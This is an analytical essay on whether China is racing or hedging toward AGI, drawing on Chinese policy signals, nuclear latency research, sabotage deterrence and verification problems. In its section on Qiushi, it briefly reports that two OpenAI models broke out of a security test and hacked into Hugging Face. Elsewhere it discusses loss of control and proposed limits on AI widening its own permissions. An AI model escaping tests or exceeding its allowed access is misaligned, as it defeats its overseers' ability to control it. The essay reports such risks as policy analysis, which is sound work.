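Ministries tend to see AI in terms of their own work. The planning agency describes it as an economic technology. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI in September, including threats to the political system. VandeHei concludes that Beijing worries less about rogue AI destroying humanity than about AI being used against the party. Chen's warning doesn't support one reading over the others, because AI could threaten the party's control without coming close to AGI.

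China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers some technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, but it exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A country preparing to sprint might want the power to keep its best methods at home, but so might one that wants to protect its companies or gain bargaining power. The draft is therefore weak evidence for both hedging and racing.

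Chinese scholars disagree openly. In July, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, called the AI competition with the United States a "knockout game" (Zhou 2026, *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*). Huang thinks that China could lose its technological sovereignty and that its decline could even change the balance of power across the Taiwan Strait. This is close to the belief that AGI would be decisive, although Huang was writing about AI in general.

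Huang's article is nevertheless better evidence against a race than for one, because it argues that China isn't set up to win. Huang wants China to strongly support open-source AI, adopt "unconventional" reforms in training and funding talent, and shift basic research from state universities to leading companies. A government already racing in this way wouldn't need the advice. Someone who thinks China has greater ambitions could reply that the article is a sign of where the debate is heading.

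Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes nearly the opposite position. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and make superintelligence safe than to rush into disaster. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed extracts in English with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's own. The interview shows that party media will discuss superintelligence as a real possibility, which would be less likely if the leadership considered the subject an American fantasy.

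Other scholars take parts of the AGI story for granted without drawing strategic conclusions from them. The dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, Tang Shiqi (2026), in *Answering the Questions of the AI Era*, believes that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds but still lacks their intuition and creativity. The engineer Fang Binxing proposed four limits on AI at a conference on November 20, which Guangming Online's *How to Set Boundaries for Agents* (2026) describes:

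- AI may make its own plans but not change its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources but not set up a cycle of expansion by itself.
- It may use tools but not widen its own permissions.

Fang evidently favors controlling self-improvement over forbidding it. If the government adopted such rules, people would have to approve each new generation of AI during a Chinese sprint. If approval took a week, it would slow the sprint only a little when a new generation took six months, but a great deal when one took only a week.

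### The November warning

On November 16, the official journal Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion," AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

The warning counts against a simple version of the not-racing view, in which China's leaders think of AI only as a new kind of electricity. Such leaders would have little reason to let their theory journal discuss human extinction. But the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also read the key phrase more loosely, as "intelligence burst." The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump, so diplomacy may partly explain the timing.

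Qiushi's website had already raised the risk of losing control of AI on July 24, when it ran Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). The article followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, but said that refusing to develop AI was not an option. November's warning therefore looks more like a stronger statement of an existing concern than a sudden change.

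Party media kept to the same line afterwards. On December 1, People's Daily published *Building a Safe and Controllable AI Development System Faster* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026). Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, called for risk monitoring, emergency drills and human backup for high-risk systems. He mentions that AI systems could get out of control, but he doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or propose slowing down.

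Even if the party leadership fully accepted the warning, it could respond by racing to control an intelligence explosion, preparing to sprint, or seeking an agreement to prevent one. The article is evidence that people close to the leadership are thinking about the risk, but it gives very little indication of which option Beijing would choose.

### How much each piece of evidence moves the odds

The table gives rough judgments, not measured estimates, of how likely each development would be if a given reading of the party leadership were correct. A reasonable person could change most of them by 10 or 20 points. A development helps distinguish two readings only if its percentages under them differ.

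| Evidence | Not racing | Hedging | Racing quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus leaves out AGI (August 2025) | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| The Five-Year Plan gives AGI one clause and no budget (March 2026) | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Beijing limits H200 imports (2026) | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Leading AI staff need approval to travel (2026) | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| The commerce ministry drafts AI export controls (October 2026) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
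| Qiushi warns of an intelligence explosion (November 2026) | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Company leaders say they are building AGI (throughout 2026) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The government hasn't forced companies to pool compute (to December 2026) | 95% | 90% | 50% |

The Qiushi warning has a low probability under every reading because it was unexpected. If China were racing quietly, its leaders might believe in an intelligence explosion but would have good reason not to publicize that belief. Company statements don't help distinguish the readings because founders would probably say the same things whatever the leadership wanted.

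If the three readings start out equally likely and the items are independent, multiplying the percentages gives hedging about 65 percent, not racing 29 percent and racing quietly 5 percent. These results are much less precise than they look. The travel approvals and the draft export controls, for example, may both reflect a general fear of losing technology to the United States, in which case they shouldn't count separately.

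The judgment that hedging is more likely than not racing is especially fragile, because it depends on whether the travel approvals, the export controls and the Qiushi warning are related to AGI. An analyst who accepts the same facts but thinks they have nothing to do with AGI would judge not racing slightly more likely than hedging.

The low figure for racing quietly depends mostly on the H200 limits and the absence of pooled compute. Without those two items, the figure would rise to about 23 percent. Someone who thinks Beijing expects a long race, in which Huawei's growth matters more than this year's chips, should therefore take this reading more seriously.

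These figures all describe the leadership. The evidence is much stronger that the companies are trying to build AGI, although their leaders may not think they have to get there first. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University quotes its deputy director, Cai Cuihong, describing China's catch-up effort as organized around America's closed frontier models. That fits a company that wants AGI and is willing to let others lead the way.

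### Signs that would tell the readings apart

A hedging government is hard to distinguish from one that isn't racing until a warning arrives, and it looks like a racer once it orders a sprint. The best evidence of hedging would therefore be preparations that have no ordinary use, or a sudden change in behavior after news about frontier AI.

| What to watch | If China isn't racing | If China is hedging | If China is racing quietly |
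|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in private data centers | Owners use them as they like | The government arranges to take them back in an emergency | A few laboratories receive other companies' chips |
| Imports of advanced chips | Limits favor local suppliers | Limits stay until a warning arrives | Beijing lets in almost everything it can get |
| Laboratories' best methods | Companies publish when it helps their business | Publication continues, since laboratories learn from one another | Several leading laboratories stop publishing at about the same time |
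| Leading researchers | They move for money and interest | Officials list them and plan their assignments | Many join one project and disappear from conferences |
| Reaction to an American breakthrough | Companies copy whatever is useful | A reserve plan turns into a sprint | Little changes, because the effort is already under way |

Forced pooling of compute would be the strongest sign that a sprint had started. If it is 20 times as likely when China is racing as when it isn't, an observer who gave racing a 5 percent chance would have to raise that to about 51 percent after seeing it. In the table, the Qiushi warning changes the odds between hedging and not racing by a factor of only 1.5.

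The timing of a sprint would show whether China had been hedging or racing quietly. If the government began pooling chips within weeks of an American breakthrough, it had probably been hedging until then. If the pooling had begun a year before the breakthrough, quiet racing would be a much more plausible reading. Outsiders could easily confuse the two, especially if they learned about the project only some time after it began.

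Secrecy is harder to interpret, because governments and companies have reasons for it other than racing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines two ways Beijing might respond to models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In one, officials test the strongest Chinese models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. In the other, developers share such models with important ministries and large companies before anyone else can use them. Either response would keep the best models out of public view for a while, even if China were not racing toward AGI.

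Knowing who uses a hidden model, and for what, would be more informative. Sharing it with banks and power companies so they can fix their software would suggest a security program. If a laboratory kept it to build the next model and turned away paying customers to free up chips, a race would be more likely. A company might also stop releasing its models because it wanted to charge for them, so secrecy at one laboratory would be much weaker evidence of a race than secrecy at five.

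Researchers may be easier to track than chips, because papers list their authors' employers and conferences publish their programs. If 50 people who had trained large models at rival companies stopped publishing within a few months, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a common project. The travel approvals make this harder to judge, because researchers may now miss conferences for reasons unrelated to a sprint.

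Quieter administrative steps could also reveal a hedger. It might pay data center owners for the right to take back their chips, test whether different companies' systems can work together, or ask a particular office to judge when AGI is close. The Five-Year Plan's proposals to monitor and schedule computing power across the country are a small step in this direction, though they also help ordinary users find spare capacity. A contract that paid a company to give up its chips within a week would be much harder to explain unless the government was planning for a possible sprint.

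## Whether a latent capacity deters rivals or provokes them

A government that can't tell whether China is hedging still has to decide how to respond, and its response can greatly change the hedge's value. In the earlier worked example, the hedge was worth 20.2 when AGI had a 20 percent chance of being decisive and a late sprint had a 35 percent chance of success. If rivals responded to the preparations by cutting off chips or speeding up their own work, and the sprint's chance of success fell to 25 percent, the hedge would be worth only 4.2. If rivals slowed down instead, and the chance rose to 45 percent, it would be worth 36.2.

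Nobody has studied how rivals react to an unused option to sprint toward AGI, so the best evidence comes from nuclear latency, which means having the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but not having built them. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counted 33 countries that have developed the most sensitive nuclear technology since the 1940s; only ten countries have built a nuclear weapon.

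### Hedging and sprinting toward the bomb

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes countries that hedge from countries that sprint. Hedgers acquire much of what a bomb requires but put off the decision to build one. Countries that sprint have decided to build a bomb and do so as fast as they can, without much effort to hide. Narang treats secret programs as a different strategy because they give up speed to avoid being stopped.

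An unarmed country can use its technology to deter others in three ways, according to Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*:

- **Proliferation:** The country threatens to build nuclear weapons if others do something it strongly opposes. A Yugoslav general made this threat in 1977, in case anyone attacked his country.
- **Delayed attack:** The country threatens to build weapons and then use them in retaliation.
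- **Doubt:** The country is so close to a bomb that rivals can't be sure it doesn't already have one.

All three have weaknesses. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may have time to prevent it. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the country that made it, and the threat itself may provoke an attack. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) says success is more likely when the country can make bomb material, the stakes are high, and the country can reassure others that it isn't set on arming.

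Reassurance matters because a threat works only if the other side expects to avoid the punishment by holding back. If a country's rivals think it will build a bomb whatever they do, they gain nothing by leaving it alone.

### Enough capacity, but not too much

*Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) examines how weaker countries have used nuclear latency to win concessions from the United States. The more a country threatens to build a bomb, the harder it becomes to convince anyone that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Volpe concluded that a country enters the best bargaining position, a "Goldilocks zone," when it first becomes able to make bomb material. Further progress brings diminishing returns.

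Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose a bomb would cost the target L and a concession would cost it K. The target should concede when:

L × (chance of a bomb if it refuses − chance of a bomb if it concedes) > K

The last column of the table gives the left side of this condition when L is 100:

| Country's capacity | Chance of a bomb if the target refuses | Chance if the target concedes | Value of conceding |
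|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors but no bomb material | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| A first enrichment plant | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Weeks from a bomb | 90% | 70% | 20 |

If the concession costs 30, only the country with a first enrichment plant gets it. The country weeks from a bomb is more frightening, but a deal with it achieves less.

In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) disagrees with Volpe about the risks of getting close to a bomb, arguing that a shorter path to one makes the threat more believable. They may differ partly because Volpe mainly studies how countries extract concessions, while Fuhrmann mainly studies how they discourage attacks. Both think reassurance is essential.

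A hedger that wants the leader in AI to slow down faces the same trade-off. It has to convince the leader that it would sprint if the leader raced, but wouldn't if the leader held back.

### Deterrence or disputes?

Fuhrmann tested the effects of latency on pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010. With research assistants and nuclear engineers, he identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites. Enrichment plants can make weapons-grade uranium, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. He then measured how similarly two rivals voted at the United Nations before and after one of them gained this technology, using statistical matching to make the comparison fairer.

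The results depended on the latent country's aim. If its program was restrained, the rivals' foreign policies moved 8 to 12 percent closer for at least six years. If it was racing to build a bomb, they moved 10 to 32 percent further apart. Fuhrmann also found that countries with restrained programs had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Countries that raced deterred rivals less reliably and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

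Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence." They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute. Countries with nuclear latency were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

These findings may be compatible, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average over all latent countries. At the midpoints of Fuhrmann's two ranges, restrained programs bring rivals 10 percent closer and racing programs push them 21 percent apart. The average would be zero if about two-thirds of the programs were restrained. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies measured different outcomes.

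Fuhrmann's results are also a limited guide for hedgers. UN votes are weak evidence of who would attack whom. Restraint may be easier for countries whose rivalries are already cooling, so the study could credit restraint with an improvement it didn't cause. The study also classified programs by what countries were doing, but rivals act on what they believe a country is doing. Fuhrmann notes that even Israeli officials have disagreed about Iran's intentions, and for this reason considers the statistics secondary to the case studies.

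### Japan and Iran

Japan has large plants that could make bomb material, though hardly anyone thinks it is building a bomb. Its leaders have still tried to benefit from this capacity. Fuhrmann reports that a former defense minister, Satoshi Morimoto, credited Japan's nuclear latency with "very great defensive deterrent functions." As vice president, Joe Biden warned Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if Beijing didn't help restrain North Korea.

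For decades, other countries have tolerated Japan's capacity to build nuclear weapons. Its nuclear power plants give the technology an ordinary use, and the United States, the country most able to stop Japan, is its ally.

Iran also had large enrichment plants, but it generated little nuclear power to justify them, and many American and Israeli officials believed it wanted a bomb. In April 2025, Fuhrmann thought Iran might still deter an attack if it could convince its enemies that enough of the program would survive. Two months later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign.

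*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attack destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But the attack also left Iran's enemies knowing less about its uranium stockpile. Before the strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That would be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Since the strikes, Iran hasn't said what happened to the uranium or let inspectors into the bombed sites.

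The IAEA also still doesn't know exactly where one Iranian enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never inspected it.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran agreed on a memorandum that called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Fighting resumed in July. In mid-November, Iran said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended permanently, and a former senior official suggested enriching uranium to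 90 percent, which is weapons-grade, for propulsion. No verified evidence shows that Iran has moved closer to a bomb since the inspections stopped (Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). Later that month, Donald Trump said that any new American strike would target a deeply buried site near Natanz but that Iran could still make a deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*.

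Iran's experience is strong evidence that an advanced latent capacity doesn't reliably prevent an attack. It fits Fuhrmann's theory, since Iran had failed to reassure its enemies. But if Iran had not been attacked, the theory could have explained that almost as well, because Iran was close to a bomb.

Like Iran, China has a main rival that is also the country most able to stop its sprint, but like Japan, it has technology with obvious ordinary uses. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iran and Japan lack, so an open attack on its data centers would be far more dangerous than the attack on Iran. A middle power preparing a sprint wouldn't have that protection.

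### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Inspectors can weigh uranium, and when they had access to Iran's, they estimated the amount to a tenth of a kilogram. By contrast, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times the low end, and even an exact count of the chips would not show what their owners use them for. Algorithms are harder still to observe, because inspectors cannot weigh or photograph a better training method.

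A nuclear hedger can also carry out its threat much sooner than an AI hedger. Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence works best when a country could build a bomb within a few months. A sprint toward AGI might take three years, which would give rivals time to respond. The capacity to sprint also needs constant renewal because stockpiled chips soon become less useful, whereas a bomb needs no more uranium today than it did ten years ago.

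The Soviet Union gained a nuclear deterrent despite testing its first bomb four years after the United States, but a country that reaches AGI four years late may gain no such protection. Tan distinguishes an AGI race from a nuclear standoff for the same reason. If AGI is decisive, a leader that expects to finish first has little reason to fear a late sprint. The threat to sprint therefore matters most when the race is close or second place is still valuable. The leader might also fear that a hurried rival would lose control of its AI.

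China only partly meets Fuhrmann's conditions. The stakes are high, but China's shortage of chips makes a quick sprint difficult, and Americans disagree about whether China is already racing. Japan's example therefore gives China little reason to expect that an unused capacity to sprint would restrain the United States.

### Running faster and cutting off chips

The leader's simplest response to a follower's latent capacity to sprint is to increase its lead before the follower orders a sprint. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and in November it issued the rule on remote access described earlier. These controls show that a rival can weaken China's option to sprint without waiting to learn what China intends. They don't prove that China's reserve capacity provoked them, because Washington has many reasons for them.

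Denying the follower chips is much less damaging to the leader than a war, and it does limited harm if the leader is wrong to suspect a sprint. It also gives the follower a reason to make its own chips, which would make a sprint in the 2030s more practical. Speeding up American AI development is riskier, because if it looks like the start of a race, it could set off the sprint it was meant to prevent.

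### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let a rival get close to a monopoly on superintelligence, because the system would endanger other countries whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. A threatened country would sabotage the project first. Since every country knows this, none should dare to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

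Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They consider defense impractical. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Even then, spies and hackers could get in.

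Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, so in principle a hedger would be safe while its chips served customers. It would be in danger once it ordered the sprint and began moving chips and researchers into a few large sites. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same objection to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites could easily spot. If they are right, a country could pay for years to keep an option that its rivals would never let it use.

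MAIM also gives a follower an alternative to sprinting. A follower that could reliably sabotage the leader could stay behind and still prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. Hackers and spies would cost much less than a reserve of chips, but the follower would have to be sure that its sabotage would work, because it could not sprint if the sabotage failed.

### The trouble with the trigger

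Sabotage deters racing only if countries can tell who is racing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often can't. Its example of a false alarm closely resembles a hedge. American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

Such mistakes could be common. If a country has a 5 percent chance of sprinting, and alarms are as reliable as the signals in the section on warnings, about 70 percent of the alarms would be false. Even if the saboteur waited for a second, independent alarm, almost a quarter of its attacks would hit a country that wasn't sprinting.

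A country could also miss a real sprint. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made up for a shortage of computing power. AI Frontiers adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly to detect in time, and the work may be spread across many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods. A country that fears it will get no warning might attack early, and its rival, expecting this, might attack even earlier.

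Hendrycks and colleagues don't want countries to rely on spying alone. They think the threat of sabotage would give countries leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections by examining a data center's code and reporting only whether it was breaking the rules. AI Frontiers replies that this technology doesn't exist yet and might come too late.

The critics are more convincing about a latent sprint, because nearly everything a hedger prepares has an ordinary use. Their objection is weaker for covert sabotage than for missiles, since a government that wouldn't risk bombing the wrong building might still risk spoiling the wrong training run. Minor sabotage is therefore a more believable threat, but a less effective one, because it would probably only delay a well-funded project.

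### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

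Although the United States is the leader, the Rideout strategy resembles a hedged follower strategy in assuming that nobody knows how decisive AGI will be. A hedger prepares to catch up if a rival gets ahead, while a country following the Rideout strategy prepares to withstand the rival's advantage.

Good defenses would make AGI less likely to be decisive, so they would reduce the value of a sprint. In the worked example, a follower should stop paying for its preparations if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is below about 8.5 percent. Resilience also provokes rivals less than a race does, since a power grid that can survive a cyberattack doesn't threaten anyone. However, some ways of countering an enemy's weapons can also be used to attack. If AGI produced a weapon that no defense could stop, a country that had spent its money on resilience might regret not having tried to build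 AGI first.

### Restraint on both sides

An unused capacity to sprint could also help enforce an agreement. Fuhrmann notes that scholars first became interested in nuclear latency partly as a form of arms control. Countries that dismantled their weapons could still rebuild them, so they might continue to deter one another without the risk of an accidental launch.

In an AI version, the leading countries would agree to limit their most advanced projects, but each would keep the ability to sprint if another cheated. This works best if they can detect cheating quickly and sprint at similar speeds. The United States could sprint faster than China because it could redirect far more computing power, so China's threat to answer a violation by sprinting would deter less than the American one.

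Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and because countries couldn't verify that others had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow detection can keep two rivals racing even if both would prefer to stop. A country could use its reserve capacity to punish cheating, but it would need another way to detect it.

### Imagined sprints that started real ones

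A country may also respond to a sprint that isn't happening. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, describes two American cases.

In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support work on an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. In June 1942, before the American project had produced its first chain reaction, Germany decided against a major effort, largely because a bomb would take three to four years and use materials and workers needed for other weapons. The American project continued after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

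The second case was the "missile gap." After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles within a few years. By 1961, analysts had found only four, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The Americans built more missiles rather than holding back, and the Soviet Union ended up further behind.

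Correcting the mistake also caused trouble. When an American official revealed in October 1961 that Washington knew there was no gap, the Soviet leadership took it as a deliberate humiliation and responded with two nuclear tests, one of them the most powerful ever conducted.

Belfield thinks these fears may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade and long-range missiles by about five years. Those estimates are speculative, and Roosevelt couldn't have known in 1941 what Germany would decide in 1942. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb may have justified starting the project. Countries also underestimate their rivals, as when American analysts expected the Soviets to need ten years to build a bomb.

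The cases are most useful as a warning about what happens after a sprint begins. The American atomic project ran for more than three years after Germany had decided against a major effort, and it continued even after Germany surrendered. An AI hedger could set off something similar if its preparations frightened the United States into a sprint. The hedger might take the American sprint as the warning it had been waiting for and begin its own, and each side would then see the other's sprint as proof that it had been right.

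### Showing readiness without racing

Words alone are unlikely to prevent this, because a country that was racing would deny it too. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make a signal more believable. It can sink costs, by spending money it can't get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to face serious consequences later if it breaks its word. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does some of both, since a member has to accept inspections and would damage its reputation by cheating.

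An expensive signal isn't necessarily reassuring. A huge stockpile of chips costs a great deal, but a racer would be happy to pay for it. To show that a country isn't racing, a signal has to satisfy this condition:

Cost to a hedger < value of being believed < cost to a racer

Suppose a government leases its largest clusters to ordinary customers for three years and promises them heavy compensation if it takes the chips back. This might cost a hedger 2, since it doesn't need the chips yet, and cost a racer 20. If being believed is worth 10, the hedger would sign the leases and the racer wouldn't. (These numbers are illustrative.)

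Acts differ in whether they show the ability to sprint, the absence of a sprint, or both:

| Act | Shows that the country could sprint? | Shows that it isn't sprinting? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling chips | Yes | No | Roughly how many chips it imports |
| A short drill in which companies hand over their chips and then get them back | Yes | Somewhat | Whether customers lose service and regain it |
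| Long leases with heavy penalties for early recall | Somewhat | Yes, while they last | The contracts, if the parties publish them |
| Publishing the best models and methods | Somewhat | Somewhat | The published work, but not whether a better model exists |
| Letting inspectors into declared data centers | Somewhat | Yes, for those sites | The declared sites, but not hidden ones |
| A promise not to race | No | Hardly | Only what the country does later |

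Leases and inspections look the most promising. A drill would prove readiness most clearly, but it could easily alarm rivals, as large military exercises do. The government could announce it in advance and invite observers, although rivals might still worry that the chips wouldn't go back.

Publishing the trigger for a sprint would also help rivals avoid setting it off, and a government that sprinted without the trigger would have to explain itself. But a leader that knew exactly which evidence would set off a Chinese sprint could hide that evidence.

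Some evidence suggests that costly signals have less effect than the theory predicts. *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015), an early conference draft, examined military disputes involving latent nuclear countries from 1945 to 2000. In simple comparisons, countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were about 40 percent less likely to be targets, and those with large investments in nuclear energy were nearly 30 percent less likely. Neither difference remained statistically significant once the analysis controlled for factors such as military power and past conflicts, but countries led by former rebels were still more likely to be targets.

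This is indirect evidence, since many of the disputes did not involve nuclear programs. But it suggests that governments interpret signals partly through what they already think of the sender. An American official convinced that China wants to dominate the world might see even a generous offer of inspections as a trick.

### What outsiders could verify

Chip counts can't yet rule out a secret sprint. The smuggling estimate has an uncertainty range about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than the roughly 870,000 that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. A hidden project that large would need about 0.9 gigawatts, even with data centers as efficient as OpenAI's. Satellite images would probably reveal a single new site of that size, but a country could spread the chips among existing data centers, where they would look like any others.

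Satellite images also can't show whether a cluster is training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors inside the building could learn much more, especially if they could examine what the chips were running. They might still miss an important experiment, because much research uses small jobs that look ordinary. Inspectors could therefore verify a limit on very large training runs more easily than a general promise not to pursue AGI.

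Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose access. They knew the size of its uranium stockpile until the bombing began, and a year and a half later they still couldn't say where the uranium was. An AI agreement would be at least as fragile, because a country could expel the inspectors and start using its chips differently the same day.

Inspections could also help an attacker. Stephen N R reports that in November an Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested that requests to visit the damaged sites might be attempts to learn how well American weapons had worked. A list of China's largest data centers would reassure Washington, but it would also be useful for choosing targets. A hedger that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep some data centers secret, and it would then look to Washington just like a country racing quietly.
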